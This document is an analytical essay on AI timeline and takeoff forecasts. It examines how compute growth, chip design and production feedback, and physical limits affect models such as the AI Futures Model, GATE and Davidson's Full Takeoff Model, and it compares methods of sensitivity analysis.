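|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if returns to compute flatten | 7 years |

Milestones that arrive before 2028 hardly move, but later ones are delayed because most of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. Agents reach a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so the 80% milestones are delayed more. A forecaster who thinks automated research requires highly reliable month-long work should therefore expect a much longer delay from slower compute growth than one who thinks day-long tasks are enough.

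### The forecast after METR's new measurements

The time horizon has since grown much faster than the old trend. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If it had doubled every seven months since August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, the best models would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026.

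The GPT-5 figure and the new one come from different task sets, though. A computer can check the results of the new tasks, which suits AI agents, so the model tested on them might have scored lower on a longer version of the old set. If the new tasks double the measured time horizon, the figure comparable to GPT-5's is 13.5 hours. The table shows when models would reach one month of work, about 167 hours, at 50% reliability under that assumption.

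| Time horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | September 2027 | mid 2028 |
| 13.5 hours | end of 2027 | end of 2028 |

All four dates are before 2029, while the forecast with slower compute was 2033. For the time horizon to reach one month only in mid 2033, it would have to start doubling every two and a half years now, or every 22 months if measured from the lower figure. The compute slowdown is expected to start around 2028, too late to cause that.

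Faster compute growth does not explain the difference. OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4× a year, slightly faster than the old trend, which on this theory would shorten the doubling time from seven months to about six. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold each year, and compute would have to grow almost as fast to explain it.

One possible explanation is that developers have changed how they use their compute. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that progress had sped up because companies began to devote far more compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error on tasks. Reinforcement learning's share can't keep rising once it makes up most of training compute, and Kokotajlo leaned towards expecting growth to fall back. Almost a year later, METR's data showed no sign of that. The other obvious explanation is AI's own help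 with research, which METR estimates accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

If that is the explanation, research labour matters more than the theory allows, and a fall in compute growth would delay automated research by less than the theory predicts. But the theory's central claim is about what happens when compute growth slows, which hasn't happened yet.

### Two years from compute in the AI Futures Model

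The AI Futures Model includes both researchers and compute, and its authors have said how much each change to the model moved the date. When they replaced their *AI 2027* timelines model in December 2025, the forecast for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031, with Lifland's median settings. This milestone is somewhat harder than the Automated Coder (AC). It requires an AI as productive as a developer whose programmers all matched its best one, each working 30 times faster and with 30 copies. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year shift roughly as follows:

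| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading developer's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

At most two of the five years come from compute, and the breakdown doesn't separate compute from staff. The five-year shift is also measured from the version of the old model in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Measured from the exponential version, which gave September 2028, the total shift is three and a quarter years.

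The largest change came from correcting how the old model treated software research, not from the supply of chips. The old model had implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, so doubling research speed would double the rate of progress indefinitely. It had also overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up research, partly because of a bug.

The changes interact, so their order affects how many years are attributed to each. For example, slower compute growth delays automated research more in a model where research needs experiments than in one where it needs only programmers. The one-year estimates for compute are therefore best read together.

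### How the model's compute path is built

The AI Futures Model takes the leading developer's compute as a single series of numbers set in advance, and divides it in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI programmers. It accounts for chip production, capital and electricity only through a lower assumed growth rate in later years, not as separate inputs.

Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR gives a rough size for that slowdown, because Kwa chose its compute path to approximate the AI Futures Model's after 2030. Its compute growth falls gradually from 2× a year in 2030 to 1.25× a year in 2058. A tenfold increase in compute takes about three years at the 2030 rate and about ten at the 2058 rate.

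Slowing compute growth pushes the late end of the forecast further out. If automated research turns out to be harder than expected, developers have to make the additional progress in years when compute grows slowly. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason why its uncertainty could increase if progress disappoints. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for AC were mid 2027, mid 2032 and 2085.

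Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6× a year up to 2029, in line with Epoch AI's estimates but slower than the 3.4× that Dean projected for the leading company to the end of 2027. Even 2.6× requires a developer to hold a rising share of the world's chips. If chipmakers sell 2.5 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2025 and sales then grow 1.93× a year, as in the central case for chip supply, the world's stock will grow about 2.1× a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029. A developer growing 2.6× a year would have to double its share of the stock over those three years. One company could do this, but a forecast that gives only a single growth rate leaves the assumption unstated.

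### What a different compute path would do

Kwa published a sensitivity analysis of the model, but compute was not among the inputs it varied. In the model, research effort is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 90% of them, there are ten times as many people on each one. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. Kwa's median date for 99% automation was in the second half of 2032.

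The date depends most on β and on how much effective compute is needed to automate more tasks. If β is 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, the forecast date is 2034. The relative weights of labour and compute matter little, because both inputs grow quickly in the model.

The equations are simple enough to solve again with other compute paths. With every parameter at the middle of its range, the equations give 99% automation in summer 2032, close to Kwa's median. The cases in the table differ only in how fast compute grows from the start of 2027.

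| Compute growth | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 4× a year to the end of 2029, then Kwa's path | start of 2031 |
| Kwa's path: 2.6× a year to the end of 2029, then 2× and falling | summer 2032 |
| 1.7× a year throughout | spring 2035 |

The date of automated research varies by about four years between the fast and slow cases. The fast case continues OpenAI's recent growth, and the slow one matches what Dean's figures imply for a leader whose share stops rising during a wafer shortage. Neither case is likely, but compute matters at least as much as β in this model. The delays are large partly because going from the level of automation Kwa assumed for January 2026 to 99% takes more than 6 OOMs of effective compute in the model.

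### The August 2026 dates

More recent forecasts put AC much closer. The April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues moved Kokotajlo's median to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030, mainly because the time horizon was doubling faster than they had estimated. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had become slightly shorter again. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance of AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's probabilities were 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead considered overconfident.

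The model's compute path had not changed since December. Halstead, who had since become more optimistic about AI capex, listed the unchanged path among the model's weaknesses. Updating it would presumably have brought the dates forward a little, and the August estimates can show by how much.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every 5 months, and that AC would need a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in spring 2028, in line with Kokotajlo's median.

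Suppose the doubling time depends on the growth of effective compute, with the growth rates from the opening illustration. If compute growth had dropped from 4× to 2.2× a year in August 2026 and software had slowed in proportion, the doubling time would have risen to almost 9 months and AC would have slipped by 16 months. If the drop comes at the start of 2028 instead, AC slips by only about 3 months. Kokotajlo's date is close enough that a slowdown after 2027 barely affects it. Lifland expected AC about two years later, so the same slowdown would delay his date considerably more.

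Under the November forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, compute could change the date even less, because most of the chips for a 2027 milestone are already running or on order. If these forecasts are right, a compute slowdown would mainly affect takeoff.

The evidence for such early dates does not come from modelling compute more carefully. In August, the AI Futures Project's three methods for estimating how much effective compute AC requires gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs without first working out the results. But all three methods use the same compute path, so their agreement does not test that path.

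### When the model chooses the investment

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, calculates the compute path from investment decisions instead of taking it as given. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), a single planner decides each year how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner maximises the value of consumption over all future years, giving later years less weight.

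GATE also separates spending from efficiency more fully than the other models. Better software makes every chip more productive, including those already installed, while better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards. Each kind of efficiency has its own research budget and its own rate at which ideas get harder to find. Chips wear out, and compute costs more per unit when it is built quickly, which represents supply chain shortages. GATE has no separate limit on electricity or leading-edge wafers.

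Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, almost $20 trillion a year. By comparison, AI capex will be about $1 trillion in 2026.

The planner spends early because automation would be worth so much. Suppose that automating most work would double world output, which is about $100 trillion a year. Reaching that point a year sooner is then worth about $100 trillion, so it makes sense to spend an extra $20 trillion to gain the year. The planner is certain that enough compute will automate every task, so it has no reason to wait for evidence, and it spends years before the income arrives. If it thought automation had only a one in ten chance of working, the year would be worth $10 trillion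 on average, and the extra $20 trillion would not be worth spending.

Unlike the planner, real investors also keep only part of the gains, have to borrow, and compete with one another. Epoch AI itself calls the 20% figure unrealistic, and blames the assumption that AI can replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment.

Chip supply is another reason for doubt. At Patel's price of $50 billion a gigawatt, $20 trillion a year would pay for 400 gigawatts of new data centres. Even if every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine expected by 2030 were used for AI chips, they could produce only enough for about 200 gigawatts a year. Much of the money would therefore raise prices instead of adding capacity, and GATE's allowance for the cost of building quickly is too small to stop its planner from spending it.

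GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure which of several curves links compute to automation. The curves are identical up to a point, after which some level off before AI can do every task. The planner learns which curve is right only by training larger models. This delays investment, for much the same reason that Edelman and Ho expected developers to scale up in steps.

GATE's median settings give a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence, according to the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI treats such dates as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. Its documentation warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns, partly because the program that searches for the best plan can make errors.

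The feedback from expected AI progress to investment is the most useful pattern for forecasting dates. In a model with a fixed compute path, better AI brings the milestone closer but does not change how many chips companies buy. In GATE, better AI also changes chip purchases, so an error about how quickly AI improves leads to an error about compute. Something similar seems to be happening on a smaller scale, since the largest cloud companies raised their 2026 capex plans during the year while the AI Futures Model still used its compute path from December.

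## What changes if AI also speeds up chip design and production?

Most compute forecasts assume that human engineers design the chips and human investors decide how many to order. Once AI can do research, it can also work on chips, so compute growth becomes partly a result of takeoff. The extra compute affects takeoff only if takeoff lasts long enough for it to arrive.

### Starting stock or growth

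Forethought argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might create far more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasting a takeoff that lasts months requires different facts about compute than forecasting one that lasts years.

Suppose a forecaster expects a developer's compute to grow 2.5× a year during takeoff, but is wrong about either the starting number of chips or the growth rate. In one case, the developer starts with half the chips the forecaster expected. In the other, its compute grows only 1.7× a year. The table shows how many times less compute than forecast the developer has in each case, averaged over takeoff.

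| Length of takeoff | Half the starting stock | 1.7× growth a year instead of 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0× less | 1.1× less |
| 1 year | 2.0× less | 1.2× less |
| 2 years | 2.0× less | 1.6× less |
| 4 years | 2.0× less | 3.0× less |

The two mistakes add the same amount of time if takeoff lasts about two and three-quarter years. For a six-month takeoff, the formula behind the tenfold-cut result implies that starting with half the stock adds about four months, while the slower growth adds about two weeks. A forecaster who expects such a short takeoff mainly needs to know how many chips the leading developer will have when it begins. Factory plans and grid connections matter only because they help determine that number. If takeoff lasts four years, the growth of each input matters more than the starting stock, and AI has time to change that growth.

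### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) separates three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress:

- **Software.** AI develops better training algorithms, synthetic data and other improvements that need no new chips.
- **Chip technology.** AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.
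- **Chip production.** AI and robots make more chips.

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by what is needed to keep progress accelerating. In a software explosion, better software is enough. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs more chip production as well.

The loops have very different delays. Developers can use a new algorithm as soon as they have trained a model with it, which takes weeks or months. A new chip design for an existing production line must first be tested and manufactured, and a new manufacturing process may need a new factory. A leading-edge factory currently takes four to five years to build.

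Computers have long helped people make better computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips running better chip-design tools. Engineers have had such tools for decades, so the compute trend already includes their effect, but not the effect of AI replacing engineers on a growing share of the work.

If AI also sped up chip design and production, compute would probably stay close to its old trend for a year or two after AI took over research. It would then rise above the trend as better chips came off the production lines, and rise further when new factories opened. A single growth rate cannot represent this curve. The size of each rise would depend on the returns to a different kind of research or investment. A forecaster could draw the curve by hand, but would need to consider the feedback loops in chip design and production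 separately to know where it should bend.

### How long a better chip takes to matter

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes a default delay of one year between finishing a chip design and selling the chip, which is an average of two cases. Factories can print some new designs on existing lines with almost no delay, while a design that needs a new factory might take 2.5 years. The wait would be even longer if ASML had to build new factories to make more lithography machines.

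Even after that year, a better chip improves only new production. Suppose a developer's stock of chips doubles every year and a design twice as good enters production. Over the next year the developer adds as many chips as it already had, each doing twice the work, so its total compute triples instead of doubling. Two years after engineers finished the new design, the developer has only 1.5 times the compute it would have had with the old one.

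In general, if the new design is q times as good and the stock would otherwise grow by a factor of g each year, then t years after production starts the developer's compute is higher by a factor of

1 + (q − 1) × (1 − g^(−t))

The table applies this to a design twice as good.

| Growth of the stock with the old design | After 1 year of production | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
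| 1.5× a year | 1.33× | 1.56× | 1.70× |
| 2× a year | 1.50× | 1.75× | 1.88× |
| 3× a year | 1.67× | 1.89× | 1.96× |

Better chip designs spread faster when factories are already expanding. A shortage of wafers would slow the gains from chip research as well as the growth in the number of chips.

### Why the delays rule out the most extreme growth

Many models of takeoff use differential equations, in which improvements feed back continuously. Under some settings, these equations give infinite progress by a fixed date. Nobody expects that literally, but it is a sign of very explosive growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a feedback loop made of separate steps can reach infinite progress by a fixed date only if its generation time, the time it takes to go around once, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each step takes some minimum time, progress over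 any period stays finite, because only a finite number of steps fit into it and each adds a finite amount.

Ord illustrates this with a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers keep Moore's law going and run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

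Suppose that no generation of chips can take less than a year, however fast the researchers think. After four years, chips are 8 times as fast, and their speed doubles every year after that. If the minimum is six months, chips are 16 times as fast after four years, and their speed then quadruples every year. Growth could still keep accelerating if each generation brought a larger gain than the last. Ord considers this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never infinite, the default for such loops. The minimum is probably months at best, since a wafer takes about three months to go through a leading-edge factory.

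### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's model covers all three loops, though it treats chip production more crudely than research. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines takeoff as the period that begins when AI could easily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could take over all of them. Takeoff in this sense starts much earlier than the Automated Coder milestone, so the model's takeoff lengths are not comparable with those of the AI Futures Model.

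The model tracks the effective compute of the largest training run, which it breaks down as

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions that drive these terms, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI labour, with limited substitution between them. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks in all three. It improves software and chips directly, and increases the money available for chips by growing the whole economy.

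Human investment also rises once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, because investors recognize its potential. From then on, spending on hardware research grows about 17% a year and the number of chips the world makes doubles roughly every three years. The largest training run also uses a growing share of those chips, up to a ceiling.

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* explains the estimate for chip output. Davidson looked at four rough guides to how fast an industry can expand when demand is very high:

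| Guide | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6–18% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% |
| Number of factories, if it doubles in the time needed to build one | 14–35% |

Davidson settled on 22%, and would be surprised by less than 10% or more than 40%. These are continuous rates, so 22% means 1.25× a year. Dean later chose the same figure for chip output after 2027. AI chip output has recently grown faster by taking wafers from other products. In Davidson's model, that extra growth belongs under the rising share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run.

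Capital limits how much AI labour can do. Davidson's self-described wild guess is that unlimited AI researchers would speed up hardware research by about 100× if they had only today's laboratories and equipment. Without more machines and buildings, unlimited AI labour would raise world output only about sixfold.

Davidson's best guess is that the two milestones are 4 OOMs of effective compute apart. In the full model, covering that distance takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 years when AI also contributes to research and the economy. Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation, which drew all the inputs from ranges, gave a median of about 3 years. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from chips, because the automation of software, hardware and the rest of the economy speeds up together, as the medians in the next table show.

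| Time before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of operations per dollar | Doubling time of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

In this model, chip research speeds up well before full automation because AI takes over its tasks gradually. This early speedup is the main reason hardware could matter even in a short takeoff. If AI is already improving chip designs two or three years before it can do everything, some of those chips will be in use when the last stage begins. The compute available then would still lag behind the figures in the table, because they show how much compute a dollar buys, not how much developers have installed.

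### Returns to chip research

The strength of the chip-technology loop depends on how much chips improve with more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing about 35% a year only because research effort grew almost 7% a year.

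The returns to research effort were still high because progress was so fast. Transistor density doubled almost 19 times in the period Bloom and colleagues studied, while the effort needed for each doubling doubled only about four times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about 4.5 doublings of density.

Davidson extended their data on research spending and compared it with operations per dollar. The table gives r, the number of times operations per dollar double when total past research doubles, and the two growth rates used to calculate it.

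| Period | r | Growth of operations per dollar | Growth of total past research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Both periods together | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| Graphics chips only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson's model sets the return on research at 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software, so extra research improves chips about four times as much as it improves software. The chip figure probably overstates the effect of research, because factories also made far more chips over the same decades, and costs tend to fall as production grows. Davidson deliberately set the software figure low by halving an estimate of 2.5 from image recognition, and software has since improved much faster than the model assumed.

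Human research spending alone would speed up progress only gradually. If growth in annual research spending jumped from a long-standing rate of about 5% to 17%, cumulative research would take about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. AI labour could increase abruptly, since a developer could assign a large number of AI researchers to chips at once.

By a rough calculation, doubling operations per dollar at r = 5.2 takes 14% more total research, or about two and a half years at the recent pace. If AI multiplied the research done each year by ten, the first doubling would take about three months, and designs would improve about ninefold in a year. This assumes ten times as many researchers get ten times as much done. If they get only about three times as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for one another, designs would improve 2.3× in the year, compared with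 1.3× without AI.

I would trust the lower number more, and even that one goes beyond the data.

The estimates of r come from decades in which engineers had years to build and test each new process. No one knows whether the estimates hold when ten times as much thinking is done in a year.

The calculation also depends on which research counts. Davidson used the whole semiconductor industry's research budget, about $80 billion in 2022, although AI chip design was only a small part of it. A smaller field is easier to expand quickly, so the model may underestimate progress in the first few years. Davidson thinks it may overestimate progress over longer periods, when better chips depend on advances in materials and manufacturing.

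### How much room is left

Physical limits eventually stop each loop. Forethought measures chip technology by how many operations a chip performs per joule, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that current technology could improve about 200-fold. That improvement would take almost 16 years at 1.4× a year, the recent trend for performance per watt, and about six years at 2.3× a year.

Different technology could improve energy efficiency further. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is about 6.5 OOMs more than the roughly 10^13 that chips now achieve. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed this limit.

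Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow chip production to grow by about 5 orders of magnitude. By early 2026, AI's power capacity had already reached about 30 gigawatts, nearly 1% of average world electricity use, so the share could rise perhaps another 10- to 35-fold.

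| Kind of explosion | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 OOMs |
| Software and chip technology | about 18 OOMs |
| All three loops, with energy from Earth | about 23 OOMs |

The software figure is the least certain, because it rests on a comparison with how efficiently the human brain learns. None of these limits is close enough to stop a takeoff in its first few years, but transistors may soon stop shrinking. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* quotes a 2022 industry roadmap that expects this kind of scaling to "slow down and saturate around 2028". The last edition of the older ITRS roadmap was too pessimistic about similar dates, but if this one is right, chip research will lose its most productive source of gains just when AI might begin doing that research. Davidson allows for this by lowering r as chips approach their limits.

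### The case for a strong effect

Chip design is short of people, so extra AI labour should be valuable there. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* cites a claim by Siemens, which sells chip-design software, that AI chip projects need far more engineers than are entering the field. A third of US semiconductor workers are over 55. A three-month delay can cost a chip company billions of dollars.

Better chip designs also don't need new factories. Nvidia's Blackwell performed about 1.25× as many operations per unit of area as the H100 on nearly the same process, and AI systems that design chips might find such gains more quickly. They could also improve the speed chips reach in practice instead of their peak speed, since memory limits leave much of a chip's arithmetic hardware idle when it runs a trained model.

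Robots could shorten the production loop. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of robots might double in about a year. Chip factories are much harder to copy than most things robots could build, so this rate is closer to an upper limit on the growth of chip production than to a forecast.

Small amounts of automation in many fields could add up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research sector makes the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection applies here, because growth could not become infinite if each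 generation of chips took some minimum time. Growth could still be very fast, and six years is long enough for several generations.

### The case that factories, tools and power cap it

Most of Rubin's advantage over Blackwell came from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and little from design. At 1.25× per generation, doubling performance through design alone would take about three generations' worth of gains.

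New processes need physical experiments, and AI can't eliminate the time these take by reasoning. They also need lithography machines, and a decision to make many more of those would take years to have an effect. Davidson's ceiling of 100× on hardware research applies to ideas, so it gives little indication of how fast factories could turn those ideas into chips.

Electricity limits this loop less than the others. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, a developer can double its compute without any more power by replacing its old chips, provided it can get enough new ones.

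An example shows how the delays and gains combine. Suppose a developer's compute would double every year without help from AI, and AI takes over chip research on the day takeoff begins. After one year, it finishes a design twice as good as the trend; after two years, one four times as good, and so on. Each design takes another year to enter production. In the last column, new factories also open after four years, raising chip output to twice the trend in the fifth year, four times in the sixth, and so on.

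| Increase in compute | No hardware feedback | Better designs | Better designs and new factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.3 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 100× | 6.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 1,000× | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 5.6 years |

Hardware feedback changes nothing in the first two years. A takeoff that needs ten times more compute ends about six months sooner, and one that needs a thousand times more ends about four years sooner. The last row is optimistic, because designs improving at this rate would by then use up most or all of the 200-fold improvement possible with current chip technology.

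### How the forecasters allow for it

Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* assumed only a small gain from AI's help with chip design by the end of 2027. That was reasonable for such a near date, since engineers had already designed most of the chips that would be running by then.

The AI Futures Model covers much longer takeoffs but leaves out AI's effect on chips, so the forecasters use their judgement to correct for this. In August 2026, Lifland again forecast a faster takeoff than the model did, mainly to account for AI's effects on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

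Halstead corrects for hardware automation more explicitly. Halstead thinks that counting it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, and therefore drew a maximum takeoff length for each simulated future. Takeoff here means the period from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The maximum was two years, five years, ten years or unlimited, with equal probability, and Halstead shortened any longer takeoff to its maximum.

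A simulated takeoff of eight years would stay at eight years half the time, fall to five years a quarter of the time, and fall to two years a quarter of the time. Across all the simulations, the chance of a takeoff longer than two years falls by a quarter, longer than five years by half, and longer than ten years by three-quarters. Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another.

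These limits are reasonable in their general form, since hardware feedback shortens long takeoffs most. But a two-year maximum is hard to justify by chips alone, because a better design takes about two years to raise a developer's compute by half. The limits also stay the same regardless of how compute grows. If a simulated takeoff would last six years with fast chip growth and nine with slow growth, a five-year maximum makes both last five. The limits therefore remove some of the model's sensitivity to compute in long takeoffs, where compute growth matters most. In a model with separate inputs, a shortage of lithography machines would also slow the chip feedback loops and lengthen the longest plausible takeoff.

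## Where does the uncertainty concentrate?

Compute growth is one of many uncertain inputs to a takeoff forecast. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its forecasters chose many of the values by intuition. Ranking the inputs helps readers see which disagreements matter, but the ranking depends on how the analyst measures sensitivity and how far each input can vary.

### Two ways to measure sensitivity

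In one-at-a-time testing, the analyst changes a single parameter from a pessimistic to an optimistic value, keeps the rest at their best guesses and records how far the forecast moves. This takes only two model runs per parameter, but it covers only futures in which a single best guess is wrong.

Suppose reaching a milestone takes 4 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, software adds 0.50 OOM a year, and compute grows 2.5× a year. If grid power runs short while money is plentiful, companies buy generators, and compute growth falls only to 2.2×. If investors cut capital expenditure (capex) while power is plentiful, chipmakers lower their prices, and growth falls to 2.0×. If both happen, nobody pays for the generators, and growth falls to 1.5×.

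| What goes wrong | Compute growth a year | Years to the milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5× | 4.5 | |
| Power | 2.2× | 4.7 | 0.3 years |
| Capex | 2.0× | 5.0 | 0.5 years |
| Both | 1.5× | 5.9 | 1.5 years |

Testing each problem separately would find delays of 0.3 and 0.5 years. Adding them gives 0.8 years, about half the actual delay when both problems occur.

Variance decomposition starts from a Monte Carlo simulation and divides the spread of the results among the inputs. For an input X and a result Y,

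share of X = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The analyst groups the simulations by their value of X, averages Y within each group, and divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of Y. This ratio is the fraction of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X. In the example, if power and capex each have an independent 20% chance of failing, capex accounts for 65% of the variance in the date and power for 26%. The other 9% comes from the extra delay when both fail.

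A fall in capex and a power shortage are unlikely to be independent, because disappointing AI revenue would make both investors and power suppliers cautious. If they were independent, both would happen 4% of the time. With a common cause, both might happen 15% of the time, making the long delay that results almost four times as likely. Varying one input at a time can't detect this. Variance decomposition includes the extra spread but has no unique way to divide it between the two inputs. Learning that capex has fallen also makes a power shortage more likely, so part of power's effect counts towards capex.

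For its simpler timelines model, METR plotted the median date of 99% automation against each parameter while drawing the others at random from their ranges. The result for one parameter therefore doesn't depend on a single best guess for the rest, but the plots don't show which combinations of values cause the longest delays.

Both methods also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. An input can rank low because the model hardly responds to it, or because the analyst set its range too narrow. Variance decomposition is also harder to apply to dates, since simulations that never reach the milestone have no date. In those cases it is better to decompose the variance in effective compute at a fixed date, or in whether AI reaches the milestone by then.

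### What matters most in the AI Futures Model

In the basic sensitivity analysis that the AI Futures Project published with its December 2025 model, the forecast date of the Automated Coder (AC) depended most on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get faster, how long a doubling takes now, and what time horizon an AC needs. The last of these was especially uncertain. The project thought a horizon of roughly 130 years of human work might be reasonable.

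The table uses a simple extrapolation from METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours to show the rough effect of each. It assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out everything else in the model.

| Time horizon that AC needs | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5 months | First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
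| 130 years of work | 4.0 years | 5.5 years | 2.3 years |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 130 years of work adds two to three years if the doubling time is constant, but less than one year if the doublings get faster. The trend's shape matters most when the threshold is far away, so the threshold and the trend's shape can't be ranked as separate sources of uncertainty.

The most important input for takeoff, from AC to artificial superintelligence, was how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The model measures research taste against human researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median taste. By the same rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median taste, although the model also caps taste. No person is near that level, so there is no direct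 evidence that the rule holds there. The forecasters' median estimates of the rate of improvement in August 2026 were 2.3, 2.7 and 3 on the model's scale. Lifland had just raised the lowest from 2.1 after seeing early results from a new test of research taste.

Any one of six secondary inputs could stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years if set to an unfavourable value. They included the effect of a tenfold cut in experiment compute, the recent growth rate of software efficiency, how good an AC's research taste is at the start, and how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour.

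These lists don't include the growth of compute. That is weak evidence that it matters little, because the model's compute path is fixed in advance, so a ranking of its parameters would leave it out whether or not it mattered. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a better reason to expect a modest effect. It reports that most of the progress towards human-level AI comes from software in most of the simulations. But software progress depends partly on experiment compute.

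In METR's simpler model too, the date depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute is needed for automation. The other inputs have modest effects.

### What matters most in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, moved each parameter of the Full Takeoff Model from its conservative to its aggressive value with the others fixed. The most important parameters for the speed of takeoff, in order, were:

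1. The effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. How much less is needed for AI that can do a fifth of them.
3. How much faster research goes when research effort doubles.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the tasks that only humans can do hold research back.
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

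Epoch AI, which programmed the model and ran the simulations, calls the analysis "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

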